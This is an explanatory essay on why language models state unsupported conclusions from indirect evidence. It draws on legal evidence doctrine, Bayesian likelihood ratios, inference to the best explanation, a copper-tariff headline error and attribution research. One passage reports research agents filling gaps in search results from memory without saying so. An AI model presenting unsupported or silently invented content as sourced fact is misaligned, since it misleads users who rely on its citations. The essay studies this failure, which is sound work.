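# How language models draw unsupported conclusions from indirect evidence, and how this is tested

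## What direct and indirect evidence are

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use language models to find out whether a particular event took place. Often the model can find only sources about related matters and none that report the event itself, but it may still report the event as established. Lawyers and historians have long called a source that reports the event direct evidence and a source about related matters indirect evidence.

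### The wheat sale

In an invented example, someone asks a language model whether a grain company in one country sold 40,000 tonnes of wheat to a particular mill in another country in March. The model searches and finds a trade agreement between the two countries that lowers the import duty on wheat, a figure for the exporting country's total wheat exports in March, and a news report in which a minister hopes for large grain deals this spring. It answers that the company sold the mill 40,000 tonnes in March, and it cites all three sources.

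Suppose the sources are accurate. None of them contains the name of the company or the mill, or the figure of 40,000 tonnes. A signed contract between the two firms would have answered the question, and so would the company's invoice to the mill. A bill of lading, the receipt a carrier issues for cargo it has taken on board, would usually be enough too, but it records only a shipment, and a company may ship grain abroad to its own store without having sold it. If the question means "sold and shipped", the bill of lading covers only the shipping, and a careful reader would still want the invoice as evidence of the sale.

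Direct evidence is a source that, if believed, answers the question without further inference. Indirect evidence, which lawyers call circumstantial evidence, is a source that establishes a different fact from which a reader would have to infer the answer. A proxy source is an indirect source on the same subject that a model uses in place of the missing direct one. In the example, the trade agreement is a proxy for the contract. It involves the same two countries and commodity as the question, which is presumably why a search finds it and a hurried reader mistakes it for an answer.

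A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source's text is true. The contract entails that the company agreed to sell the wheat to the mill. The trade agreement entails that the duty is lower, but its text could be true even in a year when nobody sold any wheat. Entailment doesn't depend on whether the text is in fact true, so a forged contract entails the sale just as a genuine one does. Entailment can also involve arithmetic. If the export totals showed that only 30,000 tonnes of wheat left the country in March, they would entail that no shipment of 40,000 tonnes left that month. The totals could therefore refute a shipment to the mill, but they could not confirm one, however large they were.

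Where entailment is missing, something else has to carry the reader from source to conclusion. This is the linking premise, the unstated assumption behind the inference. Written out, the one that the model's answer needs runs roughly as follows:

> If two countries agreed to lower the duty on wheat, the exporting country exported wheat in March, and a minister hoped for large grain deals, then this company sold 40,000 tonnes of wheat to this mill in March.

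Few people would vouch for that sentence. Each source leaves out something different, and the sentence has to supply the seller, the buyer, the quantity and the fact that a deal was closed, which is nearly everything the question asked about.

| What the model found | The question it answers directly | What the reader must add to get to the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement | What duty does wheat pay at the border? | Traders used the lower duty in March, and this company and this mill were among them |
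| Export totals for March | How much wheat did the country export? | 40,000 tonnes of the total came from this company and went to this mill |
| Minister's remark | What did the minister hope for? | The hope came true, in March, with these two firms and this amount |

Good arguments need such a premise too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes a sense of "evidence" in which a fact counts only if it can serve as a premise for inferring something that matters in the case. A suspect's fingerprints in a burgled room count because one can infer from them that he was in the room, and from his presence that he may have had a part in the theft. His favourite colour would almost never count. People judge which facts are relevant by using background beliefs and generalisations, which lawyers loosely call logic. The legal scholar James Bradley Thayer held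 in 1898 that the law has no test of relevance and leaves the matter to logic and general experience. The linking premise therefore comes from the person reasoning, not from the source. A language model uses generalisations from its training, and a reader cannot see which one it relied on unless the model writes it down.

### Directness depends on the question

The table's middle column shows that each of the model's sources is direct evidence of something. *Direct versus circumstantial evidence* (Shaw, 2024) gives a legal example, in which a photograph shows a suspect entering a bank that was robbed. The photograph is direct evidence that he entered the bank and circumstantial evidence that he robbed it. Similarly, a dated card receipt for a baseball bat directly proves the purchase, but it bears on whether the buyer hit anyone with the bat only by inference.

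Whether a source is direct or indirect evidence therefore depends on the exact question, and small changes in wording can change the classification. Suppose the grain company and the mill signed a contract in January for delivery in March. That contract is direct evidence that the company sold wheat to the mill. But if someone asks whether the company sold the wheat *in March*, they could mean the signing or the delivery. If they mean the delivery, the contract is only indirect evidence, since the buyer might have cancelled or the ship might have run late.

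Genealogists often have to infer parentage because the record that would state it has burned or never existed. In Evidence Explained's *Case Building 101 for Historical Researchers*, Elizabeth Shown Mills defines direct evidence as evidence that answers the question explicitly, whether rightly or wrongly, and indirect evidence as relevant information that does not answer it explicitly. She accepts a case built entirely on indirect evidence if the researcher searches the records known to exist for that time and place as exhaustively as is reasonable, resolves conflicts among them, tries to disprove her own hypothesis, and writes down her reasoning. Mills warns that any record the researcher has not consulted could overturn the claim. The model in the wheat example met none of these conditions. It did not look for reasons to doubt the sale or explain how it inferred a cargo from a tariff.

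### What courts do with the distinction

*1.12 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a Ninth Circuit instruction for civil juries last updated in July 2026, defines direct evidence as direct proof of a fact, such as a witness's testimony about what she herself saw, heard or did. Circumstantial evidence is proof of one or more facts from which jurors could find another fact. In American federal courts, the law does not distinguish between the weight of the two, and jurors decide how much weight each item deserves. A comment on the instruction gives the example of someone who wakes to a wet sidewalk and may find from it that rain fell in the night. But a garden hose left running could also explain the water, so jurors have to consider all the evidence before they treat the rain as proved.

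In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a plaintiff could rely on circumstantial evidence alone. Catharina Costa was the only woman in her job at a Las Vegas casino's warehouse. After a fight in an elevator, the casino dismissed Costa, who had been disciplined before, and suspended the man involved, who had not, for five days. She offered evidence that a supervisor had stalked her, that she was disciplined more harshly than men for the same conduct and treated less favourably over overtime, and that supervisors used or tolerated slurs about her sex. The casino objected that none of this was direct evidence of discrimination. The justices unanimously rejected the objection, mainly because the wording of the statute does not require direct evidence. They also quoted an older case, which said that circumstantial evidence may be "more certain, satisfying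 and persuasive than direct evidence", and added that the Court had never doubted that circumstantial evidence can support even a criminal conviction.

Courts do not forbid long chains of inference. In *United States v. Nelson* (1969), the Ninth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to tell the jury that one inference may not rest on another. The court called an absolute ban of that kind irrational.

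Under this rule, the model in the wheat example did nothing wrong by consulting indirect evidence. Better indirect evidence could have settled the matter, such as the mill's delivery log for March together with a payment of the right size from the mill to the company. But equal standing for the two kinds of evidence does not give every item equal weight. An item's weight depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A trade agreement would exist whether or not this mill bought this wheat, so it lends the claim little support.

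People do not always follow the courts' advice, and when they don't, they tend to err in the opposite direction from the model. Heller (2006), in *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence*, reviews research in which jurors undervalue circumstantial evidence such as DNA and fingerprints and overvalue eyewitnesses and confessions, although statistics on false convictions suggest that the circumstantial evidence is normally more reliable. Jurors will sometimes acquit on circumstantial evidence even when they know that the probability of guilt is high enough to convict. Heller argues that they do this because they ask how easily they can imagine the defendant innocent, and circumstantial evidence makes that easier. A person who did the same with the wheat sale could easily imagine the agreement, the totals and the remark without the sale.

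### The objection that all evidence needs inference

The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island tells jurors, in its instruction *Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, that direct evidence does not require them to draw any inferences. In *Determining Facts*, Greenstein (2009) challenges this distinction, calling direct evidence a myth.

His argument starts with eyewitness testimony. At her in-laws' house, his friend Alice saw a man from behind, took him for her husband and embraced him, but he was her husband's brother. She had inferred who he was from his back. If he had been her husband's identical twin, she would have made the same mistaken inference from his face, however sure she felt. Every report of what someone saw depends on this kind of interpretation.

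The jurors then have to make their own inferences. Drawing on a book by David Binder and Paul Bergman, Greenstein lists what they must accept before they can rely on an eyewitness: that she observed the incident well enough, remembers it, is sincere, and uses words as they do. They must also connect what she describes to the legal definition of the offence. Video needs interpretation too. Greenstein chaired a university panel on a fight between two groups of students that a surveillance camera had recorded in full. The panel watched the tape probably a dozen times and found that it fitted both groups' stories. He also rejects the weaker claim that direct evidence merely has a shorter chain of inference behind it, because he thinks no chain ends in a bare fact and there are only interpretations that support one another.

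Greenstein's argument succeeds against the Rhode Island wording, since direct evidence does need inference and is not as a class more reliable. But the argument leaves in place a difference that he describes himself. Direct evidence states the fact in question, while circumstantial evidence states a different fact that somebody must then connect to it. He regards this as a linguistic trick, because it tempts people to think that the witness has some special access to the truth. For anyone checking a written answer against written sources, though, this difference is the one that matters. Terence Anderson, David Schum and William Twining, whom Greenstein quotes in a note, say that direct evidence settles the matter if it is taken to be perfectly credible, whereas circumstantial evidence remains inconclusive even then.

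The wheat contract might be a forgery, the buyer it names might be a different mill with a similar name, or the parties might have cancelled it a week later. The trade agreement is open to similar doubts, since its text might not be authentic or it might not be in force. If all these doubts were resolved favourably, the contract would answer the question, but the agreement still would not.

A line of probability makes this exact. Let E be the fact that a source reports and C the claim at issue. Then, for a reader who has the source in hand,

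P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E),

where P(C | E) is the probability of the claim given that the reported fact is true. With direct evidence E and C are the same fact, so P(C | E) is 1 and the only open question is whether to believe the source. A reader who is 95% sure that the contract records a real sale of the wheat to the mill in March is 95% sure of the claim. With the trade agreement P(E) may itself be 1, and the formula then shrinks to P(C) = P(C | E), a number that no reading of the agreement will yield. Greenstein foresees the complaint that he has merged these two probabilities, and he replies that both rest on interpretation and both can be wrong. That is true, but two fallible judgements can still be different judgements, and a person can get one right and the other badly wrong. The model in the example was right to believe its sources.

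The definition with the "if believed" clause therefore still holds, and it is practical to apply. A reader can usually check on the page whether a text names this seller, this buyer and this quantity, without first settling how perception works.

### How a language model comes by its answer

A model can answer from memory alone. During training it adjusts its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, until it predicts its training text well, and what it retains of that text is spread across those numbers. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, and *SearchArt* (2026) contrasts models that answer mainly from it with agents that keep consulting outside sources. If asked about the wheat sale, a model without sources might produce a fluent yes or no. A reader could check whether that answer is true, but not what evidence it rests on, because there would be no document to compare it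 with.

Alternatively, a user can paste documents into the model's input, or a search program can select passages and place them there ahead of the question. The model then predicts its answer from both that text and its parameters. A sentence in the answer may therefore come from the documents, the parameters, or both, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording alone. However, the documents are a fixed text that a checker can compare with the answer.

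A research agent is a language model that searches, reads sources and writes a cited report over many steps. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce this process to three actions: sending a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts; fetching the full content of a page; and stopping. The fetched pages form a pool of evidence, and the agent writes the report from that pool and the question. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) distinguishes this from a single round of retrieval by its loop, in which the agent plans smaller queries, reads, updates its understanding and continues until it can write with sufficient confidence. The agent therefore decides when it has enough evidence. In the wheat example, it stopped after three indirect sources, when it could have searched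 next for the company's own sales announcements. The agent also has its parametric memory throughout, and Yu and colleagues describe reports in which it used that memory to fill gaps in the search results without saying so, often because the report's required structure needed content there.

Researchers measuring how often this happens have far more reports than people can read, so they commonly use a model judge, a language model that labels other models' outputs against a written rubric. For their study of agents, Yu and colleagues had people read a sample of the agents' step-by-step records and work out the categories of error, then had a model apply those categories at scale. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on practical tasks, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade each report against its rubrics in a single pass, then compares the scores with people's rankings of the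 reports. That comparison matters because the judge is also a language model. If the rubric covers only whether a cited source supports the claim, the judge could accept the trade agreement as support for the wheat answer for the same reason the first model did.

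## How much an indirect source supports a specific claim

A reader cannot work out P(C | E), the probability of the sale given the trade agreement, from the text of the agreement alone. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the sale before the agreement is considered, and how likely the agreement would be with and without the sale.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

In its odds form the rule is

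P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)],

or in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds before the reader takes this piece of evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

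The likelihood ratio is the first of the two fractions in square brackets. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Calculating the ratio requires two probabilities, and people often give only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the trial of Barry George for the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando. The key evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. The jurors heard that the particle was unlikely to be there if George had not fired the gun, but nobody told them how likely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which makes the ratio 1, and George won his appeal in 2007. Even that ratio was questionable, because the expert had switched between different pairs of hypotheses while estimating it.

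People also confuse P(E | C) with P(C | E). Suppose 5% of people unrelated to a crime would match the blood at the scene by coincidence, and the defendant matches. If the probability that the blood is his was 1% before the test, the match raises it to only about 17%, not the 95% that people might infer from the 5% coincidence rate. In the wheat example, the sale may be unlikely given high export totals, even if those totals would be very likely had the sale taken place.

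### The wheat sale in figures

All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that before searching, a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that this company sold 40,000 tonnes of wheat to this mill in March. Suppose also that a trade agreement like the one in the example would exist in 60% of cases where such a sale took place and in 40% of cases where it did not. The agreement's likelihood ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5. The table uses a ratio of 2 for the export totals, which are assumed to be independent of the agreement. It uses 500 for a bill of lading for 40,000 tonnes, dated March, with the company as shipper and the mill as recipient.

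| Prior probability | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Trade agreement | 1.5 | 0.079 | 7.3% |
| 5% | Trade agreement and export totals | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.158 | 13.6% |
| 5% | Bill of lading alone | 500 | 26.3 | 96.3% |
| 60% | Trade agreement and export totals | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 4.5 | 81.8% |

The agreement and the totals together nearly triple the probability of the sale, but it remains unlikely. Fifteen independent sources as weak as the agreement would be needed to raise the probability from 5% to above 95%, whereas the bill of lading is enough by itself. The bill still leaves a 3.7% chance that no sale took place, which covers forged documents and goods shipped without a sale.

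In the last row, the company already supplies most of the mill's wheat, so the reader starts at 60%. The same two sources that left the sale improbable in the second row now raise its probability to 81.8%. An indirect case can therefore be strong, but most of the strength in this example comes from the history of dealings between the two firms, which is also indirect evidence. An answer that cited only the agreement and the totals would leave out its best support.

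### When sources repeat each other

Suppose the reader then finds a press report that the two countries signed the agreement. The reader already knows about the agreement, and newspapers were about equally likely to cover the signing whether or not this mill went on to buy wheat. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of the sale stays at 7.3%. The report would have raised it a little if the reader had not known about the agreement. A reader who wrongly assigned a ratio of 1.5 to the agreement and to each of ten such reports, and multiplied the ratios, would arrive at 82%.

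For two sources E₁ and E₂, the correct combined ratio is

[P(E₁ | C) / P(E₁ | not C)] × [P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | not C and E₁)].

The second factor is the new source's likelihood ratio given the first source. A reader can use the new source's ordinary ratio instead only if the first source doesn't change how probable the new one is, either when the claim is true or when it is false. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a DNA match with a ratio of 200 and a hair-colour match with a ratio of 40. If hair colour is independent of the DNA profile, the ratios multiply to 8,000, which turns prior odds of guilt of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 8 to 1.

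The export totals may not meet this condition. A lower duty probably raises wheat exports whoever sells the wheat, so high totals are less surprising once the reader knows about the agreement. If this lowered the ratio for the totals from 2 to 1.5, the two sources would raise the probability of the sale to 10.6% instead of 13.6%.

Courts have convicted people on figures that wrongly treated related facts as independent. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, a mathematician multiplied assumed rates for features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), and reached 1 in 12 million for a couple with all of them. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction. Men with beards often have moustaches too, and nobody had obtained the rates by a reliable method. In the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons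 had died, a paediatrician squared a rate of 1 in 8,543 to get about 1 in 73 million for two cases of sudden infant death in one family. But genes or surroundings that put one child at risk could also put the other at risk. An appeal court later overturned her conviction.

Sources can also share an error without one copying the other. If two security cameras point at the same spot from a similar angle and the first records a man who merely looks like the defendant, the second will probably record the same man. The second recording then adds little evidence that the man is the defendant.

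Two dependent sources can sometimes support a claim more strongly together than the product of their separate likelihood ratios would suggest. The mill's delivery log might show 40,000 tonnes from an unnamed seller, and a bank record might show that the mill paid the company for unspecified goods. Either record would be fairly common without this sale. But if the payment equals the March price of exactly 40,000 tonnes, the two records together would be hard to explain without the sale.

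### When a missing record counts against the claim

Failing to find a record is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of P(not found | C) / P(not found | not C). Suppose the company announces every large sale on its website, a search of the site would find the announcement 90% of the time, and there would be nothing to find without a sale. If the search finds nothing, the ratio is 10% divided by 100%, or 0.1, and the probability falls from the 13.6% based on the agreement and the totals to 1.6%. If the company instead keeps its contracts private, so that a search would find a record of a real sale only 2% of the time, the ratio is 0.98 and the probability falls only to 13.4%. A missing record is therefore substantial evidence against a claim only if the search would probably have found one if the event had happened.

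Failure to find a record is evidence only if someone has searched for it. The model in the wheat example did not search for the company's sales announcements, so not having seen any gave it no reason to lower its estimate.

Not finding a record can be weak evidence even when finding it would be decisive. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built a probability model of the Clark case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. After they entered the bruising on the first son, the probability of Clark's guilt was 28.9%. The lack of any sign of disease in that son raised it only to 30.9%, and the remaining trial evidence raised it to 70.2%. During the appeal, evidence emerged that he did have a disease. Adding this evidence to the model lowered the probability of guilt to below 0.5%.

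A low probability for a claim is also different from evidence against it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objected that probability theory seems to turn ignorance into evidence, because weak support for a claim leaves its negation highly probable. The trade agreement, for example, lowered the probability that no sale took place from 95% to 92.7%. That probability is still high because the prior was high, and an answer that cited the agreement as evidence that *no* sale took place would be as unsupported as the model's answer.

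### Inference to the best explanation

People rarely calculate ratios when they weigh evidence. If they hear scratching in the wall and find droppings and missing cheese, they infer there is a mouse, because a mouse would explain all three better than anything else they can think of. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Pardo and Allen (2008), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, argue that jurors do and should reason this way about both whole cases and single items of evidence.

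On their account the reasoner first generates possible explanations of the evidence and then selects the best one. Written out premise by premise, the argument runs:

1. These facts need an explanation.
2. Each hypothesis on this list would explain the facts if it were true.
3. One hypothesis explains them better than the others on the list do.
4. The better a hypothesis explains the facts, the more likely it is to be true.
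5. So the best hypothesis on the list is probably true.

For the third premise, Pardo and Allen say that an explanation is better, other things being equal, if it is consistent and simple, covers more facts and more kinds of fact, fits what people already believe, and is not made up just for the occasion. They offer no formula for weighing these qualities against each other. Amaya, in *Inference to the Best Legal Explanation*, uses the same two steps but chooses among explanations by their coherence.

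The conclusion also depends on the assumptions, not stated in the premises, that the list does not omit a better explanation and that the best explanation listed is good enough to believe.

The wheat answer fails at the second premise. A sale in March would not explain why two governments had agreed to lower a duty. It would explain at most part of the month's exports, and the minister's hope for large deals only if the minister knew this one was coming. A more ordinary explanation covers all three facts: the governments wanted more trade, many firms exported wheat to many buyers, and ministers tend to speak optimistically about trade. That explanation could be true whether or not the sale took place.

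Pardo and Allen add that explanations are nearly always contrastive: they explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. In their example, an owner finds her necklace in her maid's pocket. If everyone agrees that somebody stole the necklace, "the maid stole it" is a good explanation. If the dispute is whether the maid stole it or received it as a gift, that explanation is much weaker, because a gift would also put the necklace in her pocket. Similarly, if everyone knew that the mill had bought 40,000 tonnes of wheat from abroad in March, the trade agreement might help explain why it bought from this country rather than another. It does not help explain why the mill bought wheat rather than none.

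Pardo and Allen say that when both explanations in a civil trial are bad, the better one should still win. If they are equally bad, or if there is too little evidence to tell the possible explanations apart, the party with the burden of proof should lose. A civil court needs such a rule because it has to decide for one side. A language model can instead report that the evidence does not settle the question. If it did adopt the courts' rule, the burden of proof would be on the claim that the sale took place, and that claim would fail for lack of evidence.

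### What probabilists object, and what explanationists reply

Probabilists, who want to assess legal evidence with probability theory, are a minority among legal scholars. But Schauer, in *One small step towards a metatheory of evidence and proof*, doubts that the field has shifted to explanation as decisively as Allen and Pardo claim.

David Schum, who has written on how investigators form hypotheses, objects that nobody can be sure they have the best explanation until they have considered every possibility. Pardo and Allen reply that the possibilities are infinite, so no workable procedure could require this. Trials can work without it because each side offers the explanation that helps it most and attacks the other side's. This defence of trials is reasonable, but it does not apply to the wheat question, where no opponent proposes the dull explanation and the model has to generate it alone.

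Another objection is that several rival explanations can each be less likely than the best one but more likely together. Dale Nance imagines a driver who is liable only if the traffic light was red. The jury puts the probability of red at 0.42, green at 0.30 and yellow at 0.28. Red is the most likely single explanation, so an explanationist seems to have to find the driver liable, even though he is probably not liable. Pardo and Allen reply that the jury should compare "red" with "green or yellow", since the driver is not liable in either of those cases. "Green or yellow" has a probability of 0.58, so the driver wins. This reply works, and it also applies to the wheat sale. The rival to "this company sold the mill 40,000 tonnes" is every way it could be false, taken together, including a different seller, a smaller cargo and a deal that fell through.

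Pardo and Allen do not always count the rival stories this way. In one of their cases, the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.4 and two defences have 0.1 each. A probabilist would find for the defendant, because 0.4 is below one half. Pardo and Allen call that verdict perverse and would let the plaintiff win. The remaining 0.4 belongs to stories that neither party told. Ignoring it may be a sensible way to divide the risk of error between two parties who had the chance to tell those stories, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to know what happened, because one of those stories could easily be true.

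The explanationists raise their own objection, the conjunction paradox. American civil law asks plaintiffs to prove each element of a claim to more than 50%. A plaintiff who proves two independent elements to 60% each therefore wins, although the probability that both are true is only 36%. A plaintiff who proves one to 90% and the other to 50% loses, even though the joint probability is higher, at 45%. Pardo and Allen avoid this by having jurors judge the story as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that probabilists can also assess the combined claim against all the evidence. This is clearly the right way to assess a specific factual claim. If a reader were 80% sure of each of the seller, the buyer, the quantity and the month, and these were independent, the full claim would have a probability of only 41%.

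Pardo and Allen also argue that probabilists depend on explanations for their numbers. Estimating P(E | not C) requires thinking of ways the evidence could have arisen if the claim were false, and Bayes' rule doesn't help with that. Pardo and Allen seem to be right, and they accept that the two approaches can be compatible. Both approaches are therefore vulnerable to the same mistake. A model that generates no other explanation for the trade agreement will give the sale too much weight. If it calculates, it will also set P(E | not C) too low and get too large a ratio.

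### Which reference class fixes the prior

A prior such as 5% usually comes from how often something happens in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. Every case belongs to many reference classes with different frequencies. If we pair every grain company in one country with every mill in the other, perhaps 0.5% of the pairs make a sale of this size in a given month. The figure might be 5% for companies that have sold to the mill before, and 60% for months in which this company was the mill's main supplier. The agreement and the totals, with a combined likelihood ratio of 3, would raise these three priors to 1.5%, 13.6% and 81.8%.

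A well-known puzzle from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how much the prior odds can affect a conclusion. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a Blue cab caused an accident. By Bayes' rule, the prior odds of 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio of 4 (80% to 20%) give a 41% probability that the cab was Blue. Most people ignored the shares of cabs, and their median answer was 80%. When the experimenters instead said that the two companies were equal in size but 85% of cab accidents involved Green cabs, the median fell to 60%.

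Tversky and Kahneman thought the answer should have been 41% both times. Pardo and Allen defend the people who answered, arguing that bad driving at the Green company would explain both its accident record and this accident, whereas owning most of the city's cabs explains neither. They also question the 41% figure. If 85% of the cabs on that street were Blue, the same calculation would give 96%, and the share at that hour of the night might reverse the result again.

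*The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (Allen and Pardo, 2007) concludes that formal models have only limited use in explaining what evidence is worth, partly because likelihood ratios depend on reference classes. For example, the chance that a random person matches a DNA sample varies with the population that person is drawn from.

In *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), Nance accepts that the reference class problem turns up everywhere but denies that it rules out formal analysis. He says that researchers who use probability never assumed that anyone could pick the correct class without judgement. In *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class* (2007), Rhee sees the need for judgement as a reason for caution, because it means the numbers only appear objective.

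Others have looked for a principled way to choose the reference class. A common test case is that of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin. For sentencing, the court wanted to know how much he had carried on earlier trips, but it had no direct evidence of the amount. An expert used records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport to calculate a 99% chance that the earlier trips came to at least 2,090.2 grams. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would be far lower. James Franklin proposes defining the class by every feature that the data show to be relevant to the outcome, which excludes Shonubi's job as a toll collector. Edward Cheng, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, uses statistical methods for choosing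 between models, which favour classes that fit the data without needless complexity.

These methods exclude obviously unsuitable reference classes, but they need data that may be missing. In the Shonubi case, another expert suspected that smugglers carry more as they gain experience, which would have made the estimate too high. This could not be checked because the records did not show how many trips each smuggler had made. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a solution for predictions about many people. The cases on which two models disagree can reveal that at least one model is wrong and help to correct it. The problem remains for a prediction about one individual or, as in the wheat question, a single sale.

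In a single case, a reader can try several defensible priors and see whether the answer changes. In a Minnesota paternity case, *State v. Boyd* (1983), only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would have matched the child's genes as the defendant did. The probability that he was the father exceeds 90% for any prior above roughly 0.8%, so the parties did not need to agree on a prior. With the bill of lading, the probability of the wheat sale exceeds 90% for any prior above 1.8%. With only the agreement and the totals, the prior would have to be above 75%, and the answer depends largely on the choice of reference class.

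## Where a permissible inference ends

After settling on a probability for the wheat sale, such as the 13.6% based on the trade agreement and the export totals, a reader still has to decide what an answer may say about the sale. That depends on whether the claim is true, whether the sources support it, and whether the answer states it with the right certainty. An answer can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two, but people who call an answer wrong often don't say which one they mean.

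### Truth, support and certainty

Suppose a model is asked whether a company sold its wheat. It finds a signed contract for the sale and answers that the company almost certainly did. The contract turns out to be forged, which is rare, and no sale took place. The answer is false, but the model read the evidence correctly and worded its answer to suit it.

An answer can also be true and justifiably confident but cite a source that doesn't support it. Suppose the sale did happen, and the model has found strong evidence for it in the mill's delivery log and a matching payment. If its answer states the sale as fact but cites only the trade agreement, a reader who checks the agreement will find nothing to support the claim.

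An answer can fail on certainty alone. Suppose the model has a genuine contract and writes that the company "might conceivably" have sold the wheat. The sale took place and the contract establishes it, but the wording is far too weak. The original wheat answer fails on both support and certainty. This is probably the usual pattern, because stating a claim flatly implies that there is good evidence for it.

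*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) separates the probability that a claim is true from the probability that the evidence supports it. A friend reports that a coin landed heads, and you don't know whether the friend is accurate. If the friend is accurate, the coin landed heads, and if not, it could have landed either way, which leaves three possibilities. The coin landed heads in two of them, but the report supports that conclusion in only one. If all three are equally likely, the probability of heads is 2/3, while the probability that the evidence entails heads is 1/3. When the meaning of the evidence is not in doubt, the second probability is 1 if the evidence entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the prior. For the trade agreement it is 0, whether the reader's prior is 5% or 60%.

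### The copper newsflash

In July 2025, copper traders were waiting for Donald Trump to impose a tariff on copper. On 8 July he had said it would be 50% and compared it with the tariffs on steel and aluminium, which cover refined metal. Copper on Comex, the New York futures market, had risen well above the London price because metal entering American warehouses would be subject to the tariff. Chile is the world's largest copper producer and supplies around 40% of American copper imports, so exempting it would have removed much of the reason for the gap.

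The linguist Matthew Gotham reconstructs the events in *We Can't Always Tell if AI Got the Right Answer*. At about 10:25 New York time on 28 July, the news agency Bloomberg reported in a headline that Chile's finance minister "expects" a copper tariff exception, citing the Chilean outlet Emol. About ten minutes later, it corrected "expects" to "hopes for". Between the headline and the correction, the Comex copper price fell by over 3.25% within a minute.

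The minister, Mario Marcel, had told an interviewer that he hoped the trade talks starting that day in Washington would also cover copper. He added that other agreements had made exceptions for such raw materials, and the published interview described him as optimistic. None of this amounts to an expectation. Gotham is confident that a mistranslation was not the cause, although it seems an obvious explanation because the Spanish verb Marcel used, *esperar*, can mean either "to hope" or "to expect". He has no other explanation.

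He attributes the error to Bloomberg's AI, citing a Bloomberg news roundup from the following day, and the evidence that a machine was responsible depends on his account of that roundup. Others attributed the fall in price to what the minister actually said. FXStreet's *Comex Copper slumps as Chile seeks tariff exemption* (2025) reports that analysts at the bank ING attributed the slump to Chile's plan to push for an exemption. SMM's *Chile says it hopes to be exempted from copper tariffs* (2025) describes the remark as a hope and reports a fall of more than 6%. The false headline can explain the sudden drop in that one minute, but the accurate news probably moved the price too.

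On 30 July, Trump imposed the 50% tariff on semi-finished copper products but exempted refined copper. He asked for an update by June 2026 so he could decide on a refined copper tariff of 15% from 2027 and 30% from 2028. American copper prices fell by almost 20%, according to MercoPress (2025), and Bloomberg's *Trump Tariff Surprise Triggers Implosion of Massive Copper Trade* (2025) calls the fall a record.

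Gotham asks whether the AI had been right after all. Chile received no exemption of its own, but its refined copper escaped the tariff, and anyone who had traded on the headline before 30 July would have made money. However, the headline was about what Marcel expected, so Trump's decision two days later could not make it true. Marcel may privately have expected an exemption, but the interview doesn't establish this, so the report Bloomberg sent out was unsupported.

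The investment bank Goldman Sachs, by contrast, had good reason for a forecast that proved wrong about refined copper. Bloomberg's *Goldman Ends LME-Comex Copper Spread Trade as US Tariffs Loom* (2025) reports that the bank's main forecast that week was a 50% tariff from 1 August on all copper products, with no supplier exempted. Trump's public statements supported this forecast, and Goldman also warned that supply deals or exemptions could weaken the tariff. According to Bloomberg's *Goldman Told Clients to Go Long Copper a Day Before Price Plunge* (2025), one day before the price collapsed, the bank's salespeople recommended options that would pay out if American copper rose by 11%. Someone who judged the two predictions only by their results would prefer the headline, which had weaker evidence.

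### Schemes for labelling a claim against its source

Researchers who check machine-written text against its sources usually judge only whether the sources support it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a claim as attributable to a source if an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to this source, [claim]" with a chosen level of confidence. They deliberately leave aside whether the source is true. The claim must first make sense by itself, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

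The annotators first read the model's text without the source and judged whether they could understand it, so that they could not use the source to interpret a vague sentence. They then read the source and judged whether it fully supported everything in the text. If one detail was unsupported, the whole answer failed.

This test doesn't reveal how a model reached its claim. In one experiment, a model given the source documents gave answers attributable to them in about 87% of the cases where the answer was understandable. A model that answered from memory, without being given the documents, still did so in 22% to 25% of such cases.

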